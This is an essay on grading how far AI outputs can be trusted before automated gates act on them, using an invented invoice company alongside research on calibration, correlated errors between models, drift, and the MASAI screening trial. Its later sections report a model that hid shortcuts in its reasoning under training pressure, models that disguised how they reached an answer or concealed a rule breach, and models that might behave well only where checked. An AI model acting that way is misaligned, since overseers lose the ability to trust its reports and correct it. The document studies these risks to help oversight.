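The gains over the agent's own stated confidence were uneven. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, discrimination was 83% for a larger open model's yes-or-no score and 60% for stated confidence. Across 2,439 cases from five more ordinary sets, the average advantage was only about two percentage points. When a gate accepted the highest-scoring half of the actions, accuracy rose by 5 points on one set of tool-use tasks and 16 on another. Gains of 22 to 30 points came only from tests where the researchers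 had planted an error in each run.

They also showed the score to the agent. Success on a set of command-line tasks rose from 40% to 52%, and random numbers in place of the score had no clear effect. On a second set of tasks, success rose from 60% to 73%, but random numbers worked just as well, so the improvement couldn't be credited to the score. Most failures in that set already produced an error message, so the score added nothing the agent couldn't see.

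A wrong action can get a high score. If the correct action needs an unusual value, the small model may score the conventional mistake higher, and a company has to check marked examples to find out where this happens. The method also can't check facts outside the text, so a payment that copies a fraudster's bank account from an invoice could score very well.

### Scoring a whole run

Because accurate scores for single steps do not give an accurate score for the whole job, some researchers score the completed run instead.

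Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, applied the internal-state approach to agents. They averaged the hidden states at each action over the run and trained a classifier on the result to predict success. A second version measured how much the hidden state changed from one point in the run to the next. They tested both on three small open models and three kinds of task (operating-system commands, database queries and Python programs). In each of the nine combinations, one of the two internal-state scores had the best discrimination, between 70% and 84%. Token probabilities scored between 45% and 70%.

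This agrees with Alves and Vermeersch, but the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of task. The score is also produced after the commands have run, so a company could use it to avoid relying on a bad result but not to stop the agent from deleting a file along the way.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) studies newer agents and uses only the written record of each run. A model first splits the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller ones, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the repair caused no new faults". It then searches the record for evidence on each and labels the claim supported, undermined or unverified. The last label matters because agents often stop without confirming that an action worked. A model separately estimates the probability that each smaller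 claim is true, and the method multiplies the results. Five claims at 95% each give 77%, which is too low if the claims tend to fail together.

The runs came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, which on average succeeded in 73% of software repairs, 39% of business workflows and 49% of tasks requiring specialised skills. On all three sets, the method had a lower calibration error and Brier score than asking a model for one overall number, and it cost 4 to 7 cents per run. It also lets a reviewer see which small claim lowered the total.

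King and colleagues also tested a second model's token probabilities for the agent's final action. Like Gemma's stated confidence, that score looked well calibrated, but its discrimination was close to chance. Zhao and colleagues had more success with similar probabilities, but they were judging whether a single action was right. The predictability of the last action may be very weak evidence about the 30 steps before it.

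### Forecasting success before the damage is done

Ideally, a company would know at the start of a job whether to hand it to a person. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to estimate, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. The reward was one minus the Brier score of that estimate, so stating the true probability gave the highest average reward.

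In a simulated household where about 20% of attempts succeeded, the calibration gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12 after training. Much of that drop came from the agent learning to state low confidence, since failed attempts took more steps and only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful ones. The agent also got somewhat better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. That might help to allocate work, but it is far too low to justify an action without review.

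Hathidara then found that the agent had become better at recognising hard tasks, often from the first step, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second simulated environment, some ability to distinguish good attempts from bad ones did appear in the first few steps. So a company might use such a score to decide which jobs to give the agent, but would be unwise to rely on it to stop a job that is going wrong.

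Because failed runs tend to last longer, a useless score can also look good. On recorded runs, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached discrimination of 79% to 86% and matched or beat the trained agent in two of three environments. Lin and colleagues likewise found, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, that the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A company can count steps for free, so any score it pays for should at least beat the step count.

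More capable models are overconfident about tasks they haven't started too, though perhaps less so. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before they began. On the easier of two sets, the estimate was 13 points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Every model lowered its estimate on the harder set, but the estimates were still too high.

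The gap was much wider on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 that proved suitable was 62%, but it solved nine (10%).

The forecasts were still informative. Discrimination was 71%, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are very few to judge by, and some of the problems were so closely related that one argument could settle several. On the other hand, the list left out every problem the model thought it was unlikely to solve, and these might have been the easiest to distinguish from the rest.

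A mathematician with a limited budget could reasonably use these forecasts to decide what the model should try first. Their overconfidence would waste computing time, but it would be unlikely to lead anyone to accept a false theorem, because Khaitan and colleagues checked every proof in Lean. A few proofs do, though, rely on geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

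## Whether agreement between AI models counts as confirmation

Under the Admiralty Code, a claim gets a 1 only if independent sources confirm it. A company could check an AI output by asking the same model again, asking another company's model, or looking for a record that no model produced, such as a delivery note signed in the warehouse. Treating two matching model answers as confirmation is a mistake, but an easy one to make because asking a model costs pennies and takes seconds. American intelligence made a similar mistake over Iraq, when several sources seemed to support a claim that depended almost entirely on one man.

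### One engineer and almost 100 reports

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came mostly from Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which passed on his account but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports. Largely because of these reports, the American agencies moved from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging with high confidence that it had them.

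The October 2002 estimate attributed the laboratories to several sources. Three other people had mentioned mobile facilities, but in only one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts used the report in the estimate. Another contradicted his own story in 2003.

The rest of the support was also weaker than it looked. American contractors found that the design Curveball described would work, but this showed only that such a laboratory was possible. Other intelligence confirmed that some buildings were where he had placed them, but a CIA officer objected that this proved only that he had been there. Several countries' intelligence services considered his core reporting reliable, but they were all judging the same man's story. Aerial images contradicted him by showing a wall across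 the route he said the trailers took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

After the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers that the CIA called probable biological weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out parts like those he had described. His account and the CIA's view of the trailers now seemed to confirm each other. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen, and in May 2004 the CIA withdrew his reports as fabrications.

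*Circular reporting* occurs when one piece of information arrives by several routes and looks like several pieces. The CIA had three reports about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and all three turned out to depend on forged documents. One document mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday. Checking the date against a calendar was therefore a better test of the story than a fourth report based on the same documents would have been.

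Two AI models that correctly read the same forged invoice will both return the thief's account number. Their agreement confirms what is printed on the invoice, but not who owns the account.

### When two models are wrong together

Agreement can mislead even about what is printed, because models may struggle with the same invoices. Suppose each of two models is wrong a share *p* of the time, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. A formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* then simplifies to

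chance that both are wrong = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, that rises to 6.4%, so when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 64% of the time.

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
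|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86.4% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| Answers differ | 18% | 7.2% |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |

When the two models' errors are correlated, a matching answer lowers the first model's error rate only from 10% to 6.9%. A different answer raises it to 50%, because exactly one of the two models must be wrong. A second model is therefore much more useful for casting doubt on an output than for confirming it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to get such a warning with little computation. The second model calculates how probable the first model's answer is, without writing its own.

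Two models that are both wrong don't always give the same wrong answer. They may both misread a smudged account number but return different digits, and a gate that compares their answers will catch the mistake. If only 60% of the joint errors in the example matched, 4.3% of matching answers would be wrong instead of 6.9%.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same developer matched more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different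 developers. Some of this may be because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, but a check that treats agreement as confirmation would pass the error whatever the reason.

Newer models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the formula, when two judges with an 8% error rate and this correlation agree, they are wrong 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

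Choosing a second model that is as different as possible can reduce shared errors, but agreement may not be more reliable if that model is much weaker. In this test, errors by the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open models, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. With that correlation, a judge that errs 8% of the time and one that errs 34% of the time would agree on about 65% of pairs and be wrong on 5.5% of those. The company would send about a third of its cases to review and still have a slightly higher error rate than with two strong judges.

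Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with 15 open models, using classifiers that read the models' internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, so a second model has to be accurate as well as different.

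### Nine judges with two votes

A company could ask more models. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

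Many of these questions were ambiguous, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. Unanimity was informative, since the panel's majority was right only 72% of the time across all the questions. But a 9% error rate is far too high for the invoice company.

Models also fail together in mathematics, where answers are clearer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 problems. On 17 of them (5.2%), every model was wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on 2.3% of problems. Tests on pairs can therefore understate how often a whole panel fails, though 17 problems is a small number to judge by.

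*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to consensus. It proposes using the share of models that agree as a confidence score, and as a possible alternative to models trained to grade each step of an argument. But it treats uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition, and the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test made correlated errors.

### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question can catch random slips, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course, with 50 samples for each question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for about three-quarters of the difficult four-option science questions. Those answers were wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%.

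GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it answered without writing out its reasoning. In a smaller test with 48 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 37% of its answers overall and 20% of its high-agreement answers, so its agreement was better evidence of a correct answer than GPT-4.1's. A company would have to measure this for its own model.

Some of GPT-4.1's consistency came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, the model's majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 56% of questions. Changing the order or the wording is therefore a better test than repeating the same prompt.

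Another option is to also ask the opposite question. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find errors that two models shared. On three harder datasets, 8–37% of the statements both models accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2–11% were false. The check misses consistent errors, such as accepting only that 61 is more than 72.

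An agent's review of its own work at the end of a run is an even weaker check. Lin and colleagues point out that each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs, so at step 30 the agent may be treating a mistake from step 3 as fact.

### Detecting an error is not repairing it

Some systems use disagreement to replace an answer automatically. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) separates three things that a consistency score might do: rank right answers above wrong ones, help to decide which answers to hold back, or lead to better answers. For the last, what counts is

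change in correct answers = mistakes repaired − correct answers spoiled

Sethi tested a small model on household tasks in a text simulation. A verifier requested each action three more times, wording the request differently each time. If fewer than half of the replies matched the original, it sampled a new action. The agreement score had 99% discrimination between successful and failed runs, but the model completed the same 11 of 30 tasks with the verifier as without it. In a longer test, both versions succeeded in the same 33 of 90 runs, and the version with the verifier used 4.3 times as many model calls.

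These runs leave open whether resampling can repair mistakes. Sethi did not record how often the verifier replaced an action in them, so it may rarely have done so. In a later test with a larger model and 60 maths problems, it never replaced an answer. That model initially got only four problems wrong, and the statistical test needed at least six improvements to reach significance, so even a perfect repair method could not have produced a significant result. Sethi recommends counting the initial errors before running such a comparison and reporting how often the gate intervened.

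Majority voting is another automatic fix, with mixed results. Kohli's panel of nine models scored 72.0% on one test set, where its best member scored 71.8%. On two other test sets, the panel scored 2.5 and 6.5 points below its best member. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat using the best single one.

A score that only detects errors can still be useful to a gate, because a person can correct them. Suppose disagreement flags 100 payments, of which 50 are wrong. If new samples correct 15 of the wrong payments but spoil 10 of the right ones, the company gains five correct payments. If a clerk reviews all 100 at £10 each and catches every error, the company spends £1,000 and avoids 50 wrong payments of £2,000 each.

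### How far each kind of support should raise a grade

The value of any confirmation depends on how often wrong outputs also receive it. The invoice company's records matched 95% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones, so a match divided the odds of an error by 9.5 (95 ÷ 10).

Suppose the company replaces those records with a second model that also errs 2% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. If the two models' wrong answers always match, the second model confirms 99% of correct proposals and 57% of wrong ones. Agreement then divides the odds of error by only 1.7, and the error rate among confirmed proposals falls to 1.2%. Even if just 60% of their joint errors match, the rate is 0.7%, which is still above the 0.5% at which a review pays for itself, so a clerk would have to check every payment.

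| Support for the output | What it can miss | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The same model gives the same answer again | Any mistake the model makes consistently | None |
| Another company's model agrees after reading the same documents | Mistakes the models share, and false documents | No change to the claim grade; possibly a better source grade |
| A record with a separate origin matches | Mistakes in the record | Can raise the claim grade, up to 1 if the record covers the whole claim |
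| Any of these disagrees | | Send the output to review |

Agreement between models belongs in the source grade because the company can treat the pair as one source and count how often its matching answers are wrong. If marked past cases show an error rate below 0.5% for those answers, the pair gets an A for that task. The plumber's handwritten invoice would still have a claim grade of 6, however many models read it the same way, because the company would still have no record to compare it with.

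A record also has to be independent of the output it supports. Suppose a thief emails new bank details, an AI assistant copies them into the supplier file, and the payment agent then finds that the thief's invoice matches the file. The match doesn't confirm the details, because both sets came from the thief. The company can guard against this by storing where each record came from and who or what entered it, and by ignoring any match between details from the same source. A record that nobody can trace should not raise the claim grade.

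## Whether a grade stays valid once it controls what happens

A pair of models can earn an A on marked past cases, but the company relies on that A for later ones. By then the invoices may look different, or a developer may have replaced one of the models. Training may also have rewarded a model for getting good grades, and eventually somebody will want a bad payment to go through.

### When the cases change

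An error rate can double when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example of 400 accepted invoices, a quarter were handwritten and contained all 11 errors, for an overall rate of 2.75%. If new suppliers raise the handwritten share to half, and the model reads each kind of invoice as well as before, the overall rate rises to 5.5%, which is above the gate's 5% limit.

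Thresholds hold up well when new cases come from the same pool as the cases used to set them. *Knowing When to Quit*, a 2026 paper, describes a method that stops a language model partway through an answer that is likely to be wrong. The researchers set the threshold on a random half of the questions, aiming to stop a chosen share of answers. On the other half, the share stopped was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier lost two-thirds of its coverage on unfamiliar datasets, which are a harder and more realistic test.

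Time can have a similar effect. In *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of software that looks for security flaws in C and C++ code, a threshold chosen in one period became unusable in another, even though the scores still ranked the code better than chance. New labeled cases can fix this, but only after somebody notices the problem.

Some changes are fairly harmless. When researchers translated test questions into Marathi, GPT-5.4's calibration hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became somewhat worse on factual recall, according to *Beyond Calibration* (2026). A company is unlikely to guess correctly which changes matter, so it needs a marked sample of each new kind of case.

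Added text can also change an answer without changing its score. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning and found that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer. The model then reported about the same confidence in its new answer. Across all conditions, no model's average confidence moved by more than 8 points. An invoice agent that also reads suppliers' emails could have the same weakness, so the company might send a clerk any payment on which the agent changed its answer after reading a message.

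### When the model changes

A company may not know that the model it uses has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the developer's published safety tests.

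Abraham and Bucknall measured what developers disclose, so their results do not show how often behaviour changes. Using a fixed version number does not fully protect against such changes. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that a developer can change how much computing a model uses for reasoning without changing the version that customers see. The same model can also behave differently on another company's servers if that company adds a content filter.

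The test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues shows how much stated confidence can differ between versions. The last column gives the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Correct answers | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 7 points |
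| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 19 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34 points |

Most of the newer models did better, but Opus 4.5 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.1 without narrowing the gap. A company that switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Flash-Lite and kept its old threshold would have had a much less trustworthy gate. Flash-Lite is a lighter product than Flash, so the two are not quite successive versions, but a company could easily make that switch to cut costs.

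*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) also compared how well three successive Llama models simulated people's survey answers. The two older models matched the direction of the human result in 13 of 14 test pairs, and the newest in 10. This gives no reason to assume that the newest model is better, though a difference of three pairs does not show that it is worse.

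Developers' reports are little help with this. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4 and found that none compared the model's confidence with its accuracy. The company has to make that comparison itself.

A gate can slightly miss its error target even after a fresh test. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), researchers trained a decision model further, then certified a new threshold for an error rate of at most 10%. The actual rate was 11.6% in the only run with a reported figure. The procedure allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, so one miss doesn't show that the procedure is faulty. But if misses are independent, a company that regraded ten models this way could have up to a 65% chance of at least one miss.

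### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

A grade can also lose its value because training rewards the model for whatever the grade measures. Google described a related accident in October 2026. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended) applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on the model.

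According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse.

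In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, Google found that the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, but it agrees with earlier work by OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, summarises that work as showing that models under enough training pressure learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions.

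A gate could create the same pressure as Google's penalty, which did not involve one. If a developer rewards a model whenever its report on its own work is good enough to pass the gate, the model can earn the reward by doing better work or by leaving problems out of the report. Leaving problems out may be easier, and the developer could mistake the resulting increase in passing outputs for progress.

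A company that never trains its model can cause a milder version of the problem. If it tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that gets the most invoices through, it will tend to choose whichever prompt makes the model sound most certain, unless it also counts the errors.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Training can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. The reward that Hathidara used, one minus the Brier score, does this because it is a *proper scoring rule*, which pays most on average for the true probability. To see why, let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward is 1 − (*c* − *y*)². If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

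1 − *p* × (1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The choice of *c* affects only the last term, which is zero when *c* equals *p*. A model with a 70% chance of success averages a reward of 0.79 if it states 70%, 0.75 if it states 50%, and 0.70 if it states 100%. Squaring the difference is essential because, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between *c* and *y*, the same model would average 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%, so training would push it to exaggerate its confidence.

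Even a small bonus for passing the gate gives a model a reason to overstate its confidence. Suppose the model is trained with a squared-error penalty, the threshold is 90%, and the developer adds 0.01 to the reward whenever the stated confidence reaches the threshold. A model whose true chance of being right is *p* loses (0.9 − *p*)² by claiming 90% instead of *p*. If *p* is between 80% and 90%, this loss is smaller than the bonus, so the model gets a higher reward by claiming 90%. Developers should therefore not reward passing the gate during training.

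The scoring rule also needs a separate reward for success, because a model that will certainly fail can get full marks by stating a 0% chance of success. Hathidara included one, and the agent succeeded about as often after training as before. The rule also needs outcomes to be marked correctly. If nobody notices that a payment went to a thief, training will make the model more confident about similar payments.

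The scoring rule seems to have caused the better calibration in Hathidara's household simulation, because training that rewarded only success and a correctly formatted answer left the gap about the same. But the agent was still overconfident at the top of its scale, which is where a gate would operate. *CALIBER* (2026) describes another training method, in which a model states its confidence before and after reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger of two models lowered its average confidence from 91% to 65% on answers that proved wrong, and from 94% to 87% on correct ones. Reasoning made the scores much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the model's confidence in its wrong answers was still high.

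Improving one score can also make another unreliable. Before Hathidara's training on recorded runs, a score based on token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did. After the training, the token-probability score's discrimination was 40% in one environment and 43% in another, which is worse than guessing. A gate that still used this score would have tended to favour steps from failing runs.

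### A source that wants to be believed

An error rate predicts future losses only if errors occur more or less at random. A dishonest supplier can send accurate invoices for a year and then claim £400,000 for work it never did, just as an adversary can build up an informant's record before one damaging lie. The good record is real in both cases, but it gives no protection because the deceiver chooses when to stop being honest.

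An AI model could in principle do this too, by working carefully where it expects a check and differently where it doesn't. Models have reportedly made their outputs look more acceptable than they should. The blogger akulakov, in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, describes an early version of an Anthropic model that came across an answer through an overly broad database query, then deliberately widened the margin of error it submitted so the result would not look implausibly precise. A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes a model that broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user. These are isolated incidents, and neither shows a model building up a record to misuse it later.

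A model is easier to test than an informant because a company can give it the same case many times and can use cases with known answers that look like ordinary work. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, so a flaw in its motives could affect all of them at once.

Random checks are a weak defence against a single deception. If clerks check 5% of payments, the false £400,000 invoice has a 95% chance of going unchecked. A cap on the payments the agent can release alone is a better defence.

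### How many audits reveal a doubled error rate

Random checks work better against a general decline. A clerk audits a random share of the outputs the gate accepted, and the company compares the number of errors with the usual number. To detect a doubling of the error rate, it needs a sample large enough to contain about nine errors at the usual rate. The number of audits is therefore about nine divided by the usual error rate. If the company sounds an alarm at 15 errors, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching the change.

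| Usual error rate | Doubled rate | Audits needed | Cost at £10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 180 | £1,800 |
| 1% | 2% | 900 | £9,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4,500 | £45,000 |

The last row applies to the invoice company's B1 payments. If 2,000 of these pass each month and clerks audit 5%, the company would need 45 months to notice the error rate doubling to 0.4%. It can ignore that increase, because reviewing every payment only becomes worthwhile at 0.5%.

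A tenfold rise in the error rate, to 2%, is more harmful and easier to detect. An alarm at two errors in 150 audits would catch it 80% of the time, again with a 4% chance of a false alarm. At 100 audits a month, 150 audits take six weeks, during which 3,000 payments pass and 60 are wrong. If clerks audited before payment, they would stop three of these, and the other 57 would cost £114,000. Auditing 20% of payments would shorten the wait to about 11 days and cut the loss to £24,000, but it would cost an extra £3,000 every month and produce about one false alarm a year.

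Smaller audits are weak evidence that the error rate is low. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that after 20 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence.

The slow pace of audits matters in medicine too. Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist, argued at a December 2025 conference that AI could read chest x-rays without a doctor only with "reliable, continuous, real-time drift detection", which he said did not exist. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter's opponent compared a chest x-ray to a white blood cell count, which nobody rechecks by hand. Gefter was arguing one side of a debate, but the table supports him where mistakes are rare. Software can give an earlier warning by tracking measures that don't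 require checking outputs for errors, such as the share of invoices that are handwritten, though a change in them does not prove that errors have risen.

### When a grade should expire

A grade can expire at the right time only if somebody has recorded what it depended on. *X-LocVul* recommends storing each threshold with the data behind it, the expected frequency of the problem, the number of false alarms the organisation would accept, and the date and conditions of the test. The invoice company could then cancel a grade after a set period, or sooner if audits or the mix of invoices changed.

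*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that an agent whose underlying model changes be suspended until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest-risk tiers. The rule works only if the company learns of the change, so the company should request a fixed model version where it can and regularly run a standard set of cases to look for differences. Abraham and Bucknall also want developers to disclose changes to instructions, filters, tools and computing budgets. A company should apply that list to its own changes, since a new prompt can alter an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can.

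Running the old and new versions on the same invoices is an easy first test, because a clerk can start with the invoices where their outputs differ. It won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so it can't replace a new marked sample.

If a model made no mistakes, a company with 2,000 invoices a month could regrade it in under two days for a B, or nine for an A. A firm with 50 invoices a month would need two months for a B. If the developer released a new version every quarter, the firm's agent could pay invoices without review for only one month in three. The firm could keep using the old version, but only until the developer withdrew it.

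## What happened when AI grades decided the next step

The invoice company is invented, but hospitals and police forces have used AI scores on real people. In Swedish breast screening, software used a score to decide how many radiologists would examine each woman's images, so the score acted as a *binding gate*. American police departments told officers to treat a face match as a lead that needed other evidence, but this was only an *advisory label*, and many officers ignored it. The Swedish scheme worked well and American police jailed innocent people, but the two cases differ in many ways besides who enforced the rule.

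### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Two readers find slightly more cancers than one, but many countries are short of breast radiologists, and nearly all the women screened are healthy. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could identify the examinations that need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their examinations read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the program could not score an examination, two radiologists read it, as usual.

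The score graded the woman's risk of cancer, not the AI's reliability. A 2 meant that the program saw little sign of cancer, and somebody still had to count how often cancer turned up at that score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give such a count for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Frequency |
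|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The 7% of examinations with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Discrimination across these three groups is about 94%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the radiologists saw the scores as they read the examinations, and the count leaves out cancers they missed. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 83,231.

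Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
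| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to show that AI-supported reading would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but there were 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

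The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but its benefit to the women is harder to judge. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have come to light after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raise this concern about *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. In their early analysis, the AI group had 60 of these and the other group had 38.

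### How much of this was the gate's doing

MASAI changed several things at once. Besides cutting the number of readers, the researchers showed radiologists the risk score for every examination and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious parts of the image. They also told radiologists to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk for more tests, unless the alarm was obviously false.

Using fewer readers accounts for almost all of the saving in work, but it probably doesn't explain the extra cancers found, since one reader tends to find fewer cancers than two readers do. Most of the cancers came from examinations with a score of 10, which two radiologists read in both groups. For those examinations, the groups differed in the scores, the marks and the instruction. The trial therefore supports the whole package but doesn't show how routing alone would have performed.

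At least one radiologist also read every examination before the gate released it. Releasing every examination with a score of 1 to 7 unread would have spared radiologists 76% of the examinations in the early analysis, but it would have missed the six cancers they found in that group, about 2.5% of the total. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

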